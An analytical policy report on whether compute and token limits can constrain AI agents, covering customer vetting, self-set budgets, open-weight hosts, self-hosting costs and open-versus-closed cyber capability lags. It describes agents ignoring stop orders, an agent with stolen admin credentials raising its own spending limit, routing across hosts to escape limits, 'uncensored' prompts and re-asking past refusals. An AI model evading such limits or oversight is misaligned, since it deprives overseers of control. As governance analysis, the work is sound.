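### Are identified customers less dangerous?

Defenders of high limits can reply that large customers need less restriction. The provider knows who they are, has signed contracts with them, and can sue them or close their accounts. A bank has much more to lose from an attack traced to its account than an anonymous person with a prepaid card. Ansari discusses proposals for "know your customer" rules, modeled on those in banking, that would require computing companies to verify customers and keep records. Such checks should deter a company from using agents for crime as a matter of policy.

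They do less to stop an employee who misuses the company's account, because the provider has verified the company and the employee has a valid key. The more the company normally uses, the easier it is to hide an attack in its traffic. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, less than 0.1% of the $225,000 that ten GPT-5.5 units cost for 30 days, so no alarm based on total spending would detect it.

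A thief who steals a large customer's key also gets its higher limits, which makes the key worth more to the thief than one from a new account. Microsoft cites a 2024 report by the security company Sysdig on attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models, which Sysdig called "LLMjacking". If the customer also has zero data retention, the provider will have little content to examine afterwards.

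Many large customers also resell what they buy. A software company may offer an agent to thousands of businesses, each with its own staff. The provider's identity check then covers only the software company, and the provider has to depend on that company to check the people who give the agent its tasks. Anthropic also lets some products built on Claude pass the zero-retention option on to their own business customers.

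Identity checks have even less effect when the agent itself causes the harm, because an agent can misunderstand its instructions or ignore an order to stop even if the account belongs to an honest and careful company. Liability gives the company a reason to supervise its agents, but it does not deter the agents themselves.

### Budgets that customers set themselves

Large customers often limit their own agents. They can do this in the provider's settings or with a gateway, a program that sits between the company's software and the model providers and counts every request. A company can use one gateway for several providers, which gives it a combined count that no single provider has.

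Anthropic lets an organization divide its account into workspaces and set spending and rate limits for each. According to its documentation, a spending limit on the default workspace may not stop sessions of Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents in its cloud, although the limit for the whole organization does. A customer that reaches a limit it set itself can raise or remove that limit and continue at once, but it cannot do this with Anthropic's own cap.

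Microsoft's TokenOps shows how well a customer's own controls can work. It checks a run's total spending before each call and can switch to a cheaper model, shorten the prompt or stop the run. Once a run is stopped, its calls fail until a human operator resumes it. The rules are ordinary code outside the model, so the agent cannot override them. In 27 trials, average spending per run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the budget rose from 18 to 26.

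These trials tested protection against waste, with budgets far below the cost of AISI's network attacks. TokenOps detects loops, stalls and overspending, but Microsoft says the tool cannot judge whether the spending produced a correct answer. TokenOps also couldn't recognize an efficient attack that stayed within its budget.

A customer's budget also limits use only as long as the customer enforces it. A manager can raise it, and an employee with a direct key to the provider can bypass the gateway. Anthropic lets administrators change workspace limits through software, so an agent that obtained an administrator's credentials could raise its own limit, up to the ceiling for the whole organization.

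## Who runs open-weight models, and who can limit them?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model without the developer's involvement, so the developer may have no requests to count or refuse. If it also sells the model through its own API, it can set rate limits and close accounts, but only for that API's customers.

The developer can't take the weights back either, because deleting them from its own website doesn't remove them from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a report from the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, compares weights to ordinary software, which people can copy, modify and build into products the developer never sees. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. The developer's last real chance to limit use is therefore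 when it decides whether to release the model.

Compute limits can reach much of the use of open-weight models, because many users send their requests to a company that runs the model and counts their tokens. Who can limit an agent depends on whether it uses a hosting company's API, rented chips or hardware that its user owns.

### An API run by a hosting company

A company that hosts an open-weight model has the same technical powers over it as OpenAI has over GPT-6 Astra. It can count a customer's tokens and refuse further requests. It can also check prompts and answers for misuse, unless it has promised its customers not to.

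But the host is rarely the only company selling access to the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses data for the last three months of 2025 from AI Ping, a service that routes requests among hosts. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 23 served DeepSeek-V3/R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and 23 served the later DeepSeek-V3.1. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports that 20 or more companies commonly serve popular open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B.

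These services are not identical. Gao and colleagues compared 19 offerings of gpt-oss-120B:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed, tokens per second | 248 | 2,988 |
| Price per million tokens, at three input tokens to one output token | $0.20 | $0.65 |
| Score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Longest input handled reliably, in tokens | 90,000 | 130,000 |

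Six of the 19 offerings stored the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory, and these scored about nine points lower on average on the mathematics test. A customer who has to change hosts may therefore get a slower or slightly weaker version of the model, but this is a much smaller loss than having no access at all.

### Why one strict host isn't enough

Li and colleagues describe how a customer, or a routing program acting for the customer, chooses a host. For a request *r* to a model *m*, the hosts that could handle it form the set

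F(r, m) = { p : p supports the request's format, W_p ≥ w_r, and p is available }

where *p* is a host, *W_p* is the longest input it accepts for that model and *w_r* is the length the request needs. The program then picks the host in this set with the best combination of delay, cost, speed and risk of errors. The formula wasn't designed to describe safety limits, but it shows what would happen to one. A host that refuses a customer who has reached a limit becomes unavailable and drops out of the set, and the program sends the request to another. The agent stops only if the set is empty.

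A customer's total allowance is the sum of the allowances at all the hosts it uses. If each of the 23 hosts of DeepSeek-V3.1 allowed 30,000 tokens a minute, a customer using all of them could process 690,000 tokens a minute. A task of 100 million tokens would then take at least 2.4 hours, compared with 2.3 days with one host. A single agent working at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, about 79,000 tokens a minute, would need accounts with only three hosts. When an agent switches hosts, the new host has to process the agent's history again because it has none of it in its cache.

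Customers already have reasons to spread their requests across hosts, since doing so can save money or time. In two examples, Li and colleagues calculated the effect of choosing among hosts. It lowered the cost of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 37.8% compared with using the developer's own API. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised average output speed by about 90%. Software that switches hosts for these reasons can also switch when a host enforces a limit.

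A strict host would probably lose customers to a lax one. This is an inference from how easily customers can switch, because the comparisons above cover price and performance, not strictness. Some evidence suggests that customers can be slow to switch. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older models after newer versions came out, probably because they had already tested their software with the older ones. But a customer who stays with a familiar service because it works has little reason to stay once it refuses requests, and an attacker has even less reason.

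A strict limit would work better for a model with few hosts. Two or three companies could all adopt the same limit, but one uncooperative company among 23 could undermine it. Li and colleagues found that hosts offered general-purpose versions of the Qwen models more widely than versions trained for reasoning or for following instructions. Even if every host adopted the limit, determined users could still run the model on rented or owned hardware if they could afford it.

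A routing service could apply a combined limit across hosts, because it handles one customer's requests to many of them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account, records the time, model, host and token count of each request, and whether the model called a tool. But OpenRouter can limit only the traffic that passes through it, and customers can open accounts directly with the hosts.

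### Rented chips

A user can also rent a machine from a cloud company, install the model on it and send requests there. The cloud company normally charges for the machine's time, whether the model is working or idle, so it doesn't need to count tokens. It knows which account is paying, what hardware the customer rented and for how long, and roughly how much data goes in and out. Prompts and answers stay on the rented machine, so to learn what an agent was doing, the company would usually have to inspect the machine or ask the customer.

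The cloud company can still stop the agent. SentinelLABS notes that cloud companies can disable machines, revoke credentials and block network connections. They could also limit the number of chips that one customer rents. But these controls are crude, because disabling a machine stops everything on it, and a limit on chips affects customers who train models or run scientific simulations as much as those who run agents. The customer can also copy the weights to a machine at another company and start again.

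According to SentinelLABS, such controls often don't exist at small hosting companies. This is probably too pessimistic, because a small company can also switch off a machine it owns. The bigger problem is that outsiders who notice an attack may have no contractual or legal power to make the company act. A cloud company that isn't looking for misuse may also have no reason to suspect any.

### Owned hardware

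When the user owns the hardware, nobody else directly controls the model. The owner can install a usage meter, for example to share one machine among a business's departments, but can remove it just as easily.

An internet provider can see that the machine running the agent is connecting to other machines, and the target of an attack may notice the attack, but neither can count the model's tokens or read its reasoning. If the agent works only on local files, it doesn't need to send any data over the internet.

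To stop such an agent from outside, the authorities would have to identify the machine and its owner, then seize the machine or cut off its power or internet connection. Cutting the connection would stop an attack on another network, but the model would keep running. The main limits on use are therefore the speed and cost of the hardware and how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

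### What marketplaces can count

The largest public record of how people use hosted open-weight models comes from OpenRouter. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Most of them worked for OpenRouter, and two were at the investment firm a16z. Their records included the model, host, time and token count, but not the text of prompts or answers. Most comparisons between models cover November 3, 2024, to November 30, 2025. They counted a model as open if its weights were publicly available, and added up input and output tokens for each week.

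Open-weight models' share of all tokens had reached about a third by late 2025. It averaged about 27% over the period, split almost equally between Chinese models and others.

Those figures are now out of date. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That is 29 times the weekly volume of a year earlier and about twice the total covered by the study. The venture investor Tunguz found that, in the latest snapshot analyzed, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of tokens from models that OpenRouter's data named individually.

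Vercel, which runs a similar service called AI Gateway, has seen the same shift. The figures for April to July come from its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and the following month's index, and the August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
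| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In August, customers paid about an eighth as much for the average open-weight token as for the average closed one. A spending cap designed for closed models would therefore allow about eight times as many tokens on open ones. A host that wanted to limit the length of an agent's run would do better to cap tokens rather than spending.

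These figures show that a growing share of the traffic on OpenRouter and Vercel uses models that customers could move to another host, or run themselves, if a limit got in their way. Some people also take them as a sign that AI use is moving beyond anyone's control, but the two services could report this traffic only because they metered every token.

They also give little information about how agents use open-weight models. Token totals don't distinguish an agent's work, which could include breaking into a network, from a fictional conversation. Aubakirova and colleagues estimated that roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight tokens and programming roughly 15 to 20%. These estimates came from an automatic classifier that read up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt in a small sample starting in May 2025. The mix may have changed since, because programming was growing quickly across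 the whole marketplace.

The main limitation of OpenRouter's data is that it omits use outside its marketplace. Aubakirova and colleagues say their data excludes business use, models that people run locally and companies' closed internal systems. Small open-weight models lost share on OpenRouter during the study, but the researchers point out that these are the models people most often run themselves. Total use of small models could therefore have grown. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* also omits use of a developer's own API and requests that customers keep private. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) adds that many businesses buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google or through the big cloud companies.

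### Servers exposed to the internet

Researchers can find some self-hosted models by scanning the internet. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. By default it accepts requests only from that machine, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, searched for open Ollama servers over 293 days.

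They found 175,108 different servers in 130 countries. China had a little over 30% of them (The Hacker News, 2026) and the United States about 20% (Reuters, carried by Newsmax). Most of the servers appeared only briefly. About 23,000 accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings, and 36% appeared exactly once.

The total is therefore much larger than the number online at any one time. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a count of 21,100 servers on one day in September 2025. Many looked like decoys that security companies use to study attackers, and about 10,600 remained after Censys removed the suspicious ones. When Censys sent those servers two harmless questions, only about 1,500 answered at least one.

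No model provider's limits applied to these servers, but the network a server is on affects who could switch it off. In one of SentinelLABS's classifications, about 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can disable a customer's machine. Another 32% were on telecom and residential networks, where often only the owner can switch a machine off. SentinelLABS couldn't classify 16%.

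Strangers can also use an open server to run models without owning or renting hardware. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can send it requests while the owner pays for the electricity, and that many such servers have no password, usage metering or billing. The owner could add metering but may not know that anyone else is using the machine.

About 48% of the servers reported that their models could call tools. Agents need this ability, but its presence doesn't show that the servers were running any agents. Most of the models were also far smaller than the leading open-weight models. In the one-day count, about 87% of running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, and only about 1% took up more than 50.

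There is less evidence of harmful intent. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. It describes this as a minimum because it could read only the instructions that servers revealed. The Reuters report gives a broader measure. The researchers could see the instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of these could enable harm. That is just under 2% of all the models they observed, but the instructions of the other three-quarters are unknown. A harmful instruction doesn't prove that anyone caused harm, and a criminal can use a model with ordinary instructions.

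Exposure has probably grown since. Censys (2026) counted more than 294,000 internet addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools open to the public, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. But this count includes many kinds of software besides model servers, so it isn't directly comparable with the Ollama figures. One of the tools is LiteLLM, a gateway that businesses use to reach several providers. An intruder who breaks into it can steal the business's keys to all of those providers and use their models up to the business's limits.

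### What nobody can count

Let *H* be the number of open-weight tokens that pass through hosting companies and *S* the number that people process on machines they rent or own. The share of open-weight use that passes a host's meter is

m = H / (H + S)

OpenRouter and Vercel publish part of *H*. Other hosts know their own totals and could in principle add them together, taking care not to count requests twice when a marketplace passes them on. No one can supply a total for *S*. Cloud companies know how many hours of chip time they rent out, but not how much of it customers use to run open-weight models. Private owners of chips don't have to count tokens or report them.

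Indirect measures don't solve this. Download counts don't measure use, because a person can download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, or download it and never run it. The internet scans count servers but don't measure how many tokens they process, and they miss every server that is behind a firewall, reachable only through a private network or offline. Ollama is closed to outside connections by default, so the servers in the survey are exceptions.

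The exceptions are also a poor sample of the people who pose the most risk. Someone who leaves a server open has often made a mistake. A skilled attacker or an intelligence agency would take care to hide its server, and would probably run a larger model than the ones in the survey. SentinelOne's Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade compared the situation to an iceberg, and the survey doesn't show how many servers are hidden.

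## What can a self-hosted agent do, and what does it cost to run?

Self-hosting removes the provider's limit, but the model still limits what the agent can do, and the user's hardware limits how fast it runs. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were about as capable as closed models released two to seven months earlier, depending on the test. The best of them needs a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips, which people can buy for roughly half a million dollars or rent by the hour.

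### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the capability lag as a length of time. They take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases:

L = t_open − min { t : S(t) ≥ s_open }

where *t_open* is the date the weights came out, *s_open* is the model's score and *S(t)* is the best score of any closed model released by date *t*.

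*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. It still led the open-weight models on December 3 but was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. Among earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, which doesn't suggest a steady trend.

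Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one score. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the average lag since January 2026 was slightly longer than the three months Epoch had measured in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag of any single model is less certain. In Epoch AI's table, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, but its uncertainty interval (148.4 to 159.3) includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2).

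Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the research organization METR. Its lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. The two figures are connected by

ratio = 2^(L/T)

where *T* is the time in which closed models double their task length, 5.5 months in Mozilla's fit. Mozilla supports open-source AI, but its result is close to Epoch's.

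The best evidence on dangerous abilities again comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran them on The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack, with 100 million tokens per run.

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, downloaded the weights and ran the model on cloud servers. It combined results from several benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In the standard form of such a model, the probability of success is

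P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* the task's difficulty. A model with a 50% chance at some task would have a 91% chance if its ability were 400 points higher.

Two more measurements cover hacking. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarizes an October 2026 analysis based on a cyber version of its index, in which Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure the length of hacking tasks that models could complete.

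| Measure | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months at release |
| General, Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | | 4 months |
| General, CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Task length, Mozilla | Fitted trend | | 4.4 months |
| Cyber, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
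| Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| The Last Ones, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | | 6–7 months |
| Cyber task length, Lyptus | Fitted trend | | 5.7 months |

### Why the measurements differ

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind on long tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few simulated networks. But a token limit could affect long attacks most, so the longer lag is probably more relevant here.

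The choice of benchmark also matters, because a test can't separate good models once most of them get nearly everything right. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. CAISI hasn't published PortBench, so developers can't have trained their models on its answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns for a similar reason against using one fixed set of benchmarks to compare models from different years.

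An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind the closed models and still be much weaker, if the closed models have just made a big jump. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be as good at hacking as a model released four months earlier. Yet on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. AISI says that its estimate of the lag, 4 to 7 months, doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

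A self-hoster can make up some of the difference by using more tokens. Lyptus found that giving GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million raised the length of hacking tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5 hours. This 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress at the recent doubling time of 5.7 months. If open-weight models gained as much from extra tokens, their users could offset the whole lag on tasks of this length. But extra tokens don't always help. GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones even with 100 million tokens.

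### Newer models, private models and safeguards

Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than every open-weight model in the government tests. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot says the released model solved 81% of the problems on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these restrictions. A skilled group with the weights could probably reverse part of this modest reduction by training the model further.

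*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, reproduces the scores Moonshot published with the model. By those scores, Kimi trails GPT-6 Astra in hacking but not in ordinary coding. Kimi scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line test, and Astra scored 58.2%. On the hacking tests, Kimi scored 74.7% to Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, and 20.7% to Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym. The two-month lag in Raschka's general index therefore probably understates how far Kimi trails in hacking. Kimi's ExploitBench score is higher than the one CAISI recorded for Mythos Preview, but CAISI used its own version of the test, so this doesn't establish that an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview.

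The closed companies have also released new models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out five days after Kimi's weights, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Neither company offers the weights for download.

None of these lags includes the time a company has a model before releasing it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If open-weight models trail released models by *L* months, and companies have their models for *D* months before release, the lag behind the best model in existence is about *L + D*. A four-month lag would become seven if companies held their best models for three months. If a company never releases a model, the lag behind it can't be calculated from release dates.

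However, safeguards could make the lag much shorter for some attackers than the measured one. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards in its capability tests, so it measured what those models could do for someone the developer trusted. An ordinary customer gets a version that blocks some hacking requests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions in CAISI's tests, but it never refused during ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to develop attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. An attacker whom Fable 5.2's safeguards stop may therefore get further with a weaker model that complies.

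### What does it take to run a large model?

A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. If a model has *N* parameters stored at *b* bits each, they take up

M = N × b / 8 bytes

A trillion parameters therefore need about 1 terabyte at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Using fewer bits can make a model less accurate, but CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits instead of 16 and reproduced the developer's results on two benchmarks.

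CAISI used three types of Nvidia chip, including the H200 and the newer B300. An H200 has about 141 gigabytes of memory and a B300 has about 288, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, so a server with eight H200s has about 1.13 terabytes of memory and one with eight B300s has about 2.3.

Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would almost fill the H200 server's memory at 8 bits, leaving hardly any room for the intermediate values that an agent's history requires. At 4 bits it takes up about half the memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version is too large for the H200 server but fits on the B300 server with about 900 gigabytes to spare. So one machine can hold the most capable open-weight model available in early December 2026, if its owner accepts any loss of accuracy at 4 bits.

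The price of such a machine can be estimated from the cost of a whole data center. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt center at $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. That is $38,000 per kilowatt upfront and $900 per kilowatt a year. If a B300 server and its cooling need 15 kilowatts, its share is about $570,000 plus $13,500 a year. Over four years of constant use, that comes to about $18 an hour. A cloud company would charge more to cover idle time and make a profit. The table below assumes a rent of $40 an hour.

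Speed is harder to pin down, because it depends on the software, the length of each agent's history and how many agents share the machine. If the server costs *h* dollars an hour and processes *v* tokens a second, 100 million tokens cost

C = 10⁸ × h / (3,600 × v)

The speeds in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer changes.

| Tokens a second | Tokens a day | Time for 100 million | Cost if owned, at $18 an hour | Cost if rented, at $40 an hour |
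|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 million | 27.8 hours | $500 | $1,111 |
| 5,000 | 432 million | 5.6 hours | $100 | $222 |
| 20,000 | 1.7 billion | 1.4 hours | $25 | $56 |

At 5,000 tokens a second, the server processes ten times as many tokens a day as an account limited to 30,000 a minute. A month's rent of $28,800 would cover about 130 full-length attempts at The Last Ones. Each attempt would cost a similar amount to one using a closed model. AISI paid roughly $85 for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's own prices. Self-hosting may not save an attacker money, but it removes the provider's limit on usage.

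Caching could make self-hosting much cheaper than the figures in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy, AISI's harder network, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At the list price of $8 per million input tokens, and more for output, it would have cost at least $585, so a large share of the tokens must have been cached and billed at a lower rate. A self-hosted server can reuse earlier work in the same way. If it reused 90% of 100 million tokens with almost no computation, processing the other 10 million at 5,000 a second would take as little as 33 minutes and cost about $22 at the assumed rent.

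A single agent, however, leaves much of the server idle while it waits for its tools. A 15.4-hour run, like GPT-6.2 Astra's, would cost $616 in rent if the server did nothing else. Running four agents at once would cut that to $154 each, if the server could keep up with all four. Self-hosting a large model is therefore poor value for one attack but much better value for several at once.

### What fits on a consumer card?

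A high-end consumer graphics card has roughly 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 35 billion parameters takes up 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits with some room for the agent's history. Alibaba serves a model of this size as Qwen 3.5 Flash, and Google's downloadable Gemma 4 31B is slightly smaller.

In Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 144.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, which was Anthropic's largest model in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 had already scored higher in April 2025, so Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten months behind when it came out in February 2026. Epoch tested the hosted version, and a 4-bit copy might do somewhat worse.

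If such a card averaged 500 tokens a second, counting input and cached tokens, it would match an account limited to 30,000 a minute. A run of 100 million tokens would take the same 2.3 days and use about $4 of electricity, assuming a 500-watt card and a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The model's ability is a bigger obstacle than cost, since even GLM-5.2, which CAISI ran on data-center chips, got only about a third of the way through The Last Ones.

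### Do open weights matter less when inference matters more?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has argued that hardware could limit the users of open-weight models much more than it used to. For years, companies improved their models mainly by spending more on training. The developer paid once, and anyone who later obtained the weights got the benefit for free. But models can also improve by using more inference compute on each task, which every user has to pay for each time.

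Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a future in which training levels off at about the scale of GPT-5 while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold. Running the model would then account for most of the cost of using it, so free weights would save the user relatively little. The same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Open-weight models would become less useful, and less worrying as a way for powerful abilities to spread. Stealing the weights of a closed model would become less attractive for the same reason.

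Suppose a user has a budget *B*, and a task used to cost *c* to run. If inference scaling multiplies that cost by *k*, the number of tasks the user can afford is

N = B / (k × c)

A *k* of 100 makes an enormous difference to a company that wants to automate a million tasks, but someone who needs a single success is affected only if *k × c* exceeds their whole budget. Ord himself makes an exception for actors who want high performance on a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. They could benefit from inference scaling, because more models would be good enough for the purpose if users spent enough on running them.

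The argument also depends on where companies spend the extra compute. They can use it during training, by having a model work on problems for a long time and then training a new model on the results. Ord considers the consequences of this less clear. Some of the improvement would end up in the weights, so a developer who released them would pass it on to everyone. Recent models seem to have improved both ways. They gain a lot from large token budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models also needed fewer tokens for a given cyber task.

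Falling prices weaken Ord's argument. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in 2.1 years at the slowest of these rates and in about eight months at the fastest. The comparison is fair for a fixed task, such as breaking into a particular kind of network. But closed models get cheaper to run too, so open-weight models won't necessarily catch up. Part of the fall comes from better chips, which don't help someone who keeps using an old one.

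Prices have fallen partly because models have become more efficient. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, less than 4%, which saves a lot of computation, though all of the parameters must still be in memory. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices may differ from hardware costs because a developer may sell access at a loss or at a large profit. The DeepSeek model also couldn't finish The Last Ones, a long attack, and did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

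Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. It based the estimate on the supply of this memory, measured serving speeds and the cost of an hour of agent work, and included chips that manufacturers haven't shipped yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

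The difference between the two parts of the estimate supports Ord. The same memory could run more than ten times as many agents on efficient open models as on frontier models, so anyone who wants the best performance has to run far fewer agents. But even at the lower figure of 33 million agents, a thousand would take up only about 0.003% of the total. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The world's supply of chips won't stop a few attackers, although cloud companies could still refuse to rent to them.

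Ord's conclusion therefore holds for large-scale activity. It is much less reassuring about individual attacks, which are already cheap. AISI's typical runs against Zero Energy cost less than $500 with closed models, and a criminal group could still afford such runs even if an open-weight model of the same ability cost several times as much to run.

### Who is held back, and for how long?

Hardware mainly restricts people who have only their own computer and people who want a very large number of agents. Someone with one consumer graphics card can run a small model for as long as they like, but not Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone with about $1,000 can rent a server for a day at the assumed price and run Kimi on it, if they can set it up and a cloud company accepts them as a customer. Established criminal groups, medium-sized companies and governments can afford to run such a server permanently.

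Running large numbers of agents is still expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra used about 1,300 tokens a second on Zero Energy. A thousand agents at that rate would need about 263 servers producing 5,000 tokens a second each, which would cost $10,500 an hour to rent at the assumed price or $150 million to buy. If caching cut the work to a tenth, they would need about 26 servers, at $1,050 an hour. A government or a large company could pay either hourly rate, but most criminals couldn't pay the higher one for long. An order for hundreds of servers would also attract more attention than an order for one.

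People who can rent a server still have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Recently, general abilities have been available only through metered services for about two to six months after their public release, and hacking ability for four to seven. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if the cyber lag stays the same, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability will appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could take longer if open-weight developers can't reproduce the recent jumps in capability, or if more of them remove hacking data from training, as Moonshot did. It could also take less time, since the lag AISI measured was shorter in 2026 than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

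People with only a consumer graphics card will have to wait longer. The small Alibaba model trailed the closed frontier by at least ten months on general ability. With a similar lag, a single card could run a model at GPT-6.2 Astra's level no earlier than September 2027. The wait is probably longer still for long network attacks, because open-weight models have trailed the most on those tasks.

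## How do AI developers run agents internally, and what limits them?

An AI developer that runs agents for its own work is both the provider and the user. It can count every token and stop any agent, but it also decides how much compute its staff may use, and it wants their work done quickly. The leading developers ration compute internally, but in 2026 they did so mainly to share out scarce chips. They tightened control over their agents mostly after something had gone wrong.

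### How internal use differs from a customer's

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. The report describes three ways this can differ from selling access. The system may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get. Employees, or other AI systems inside the company, can use it when outsiders can't. The company can also apply it to especially valuable work, such as automating its own AI research.

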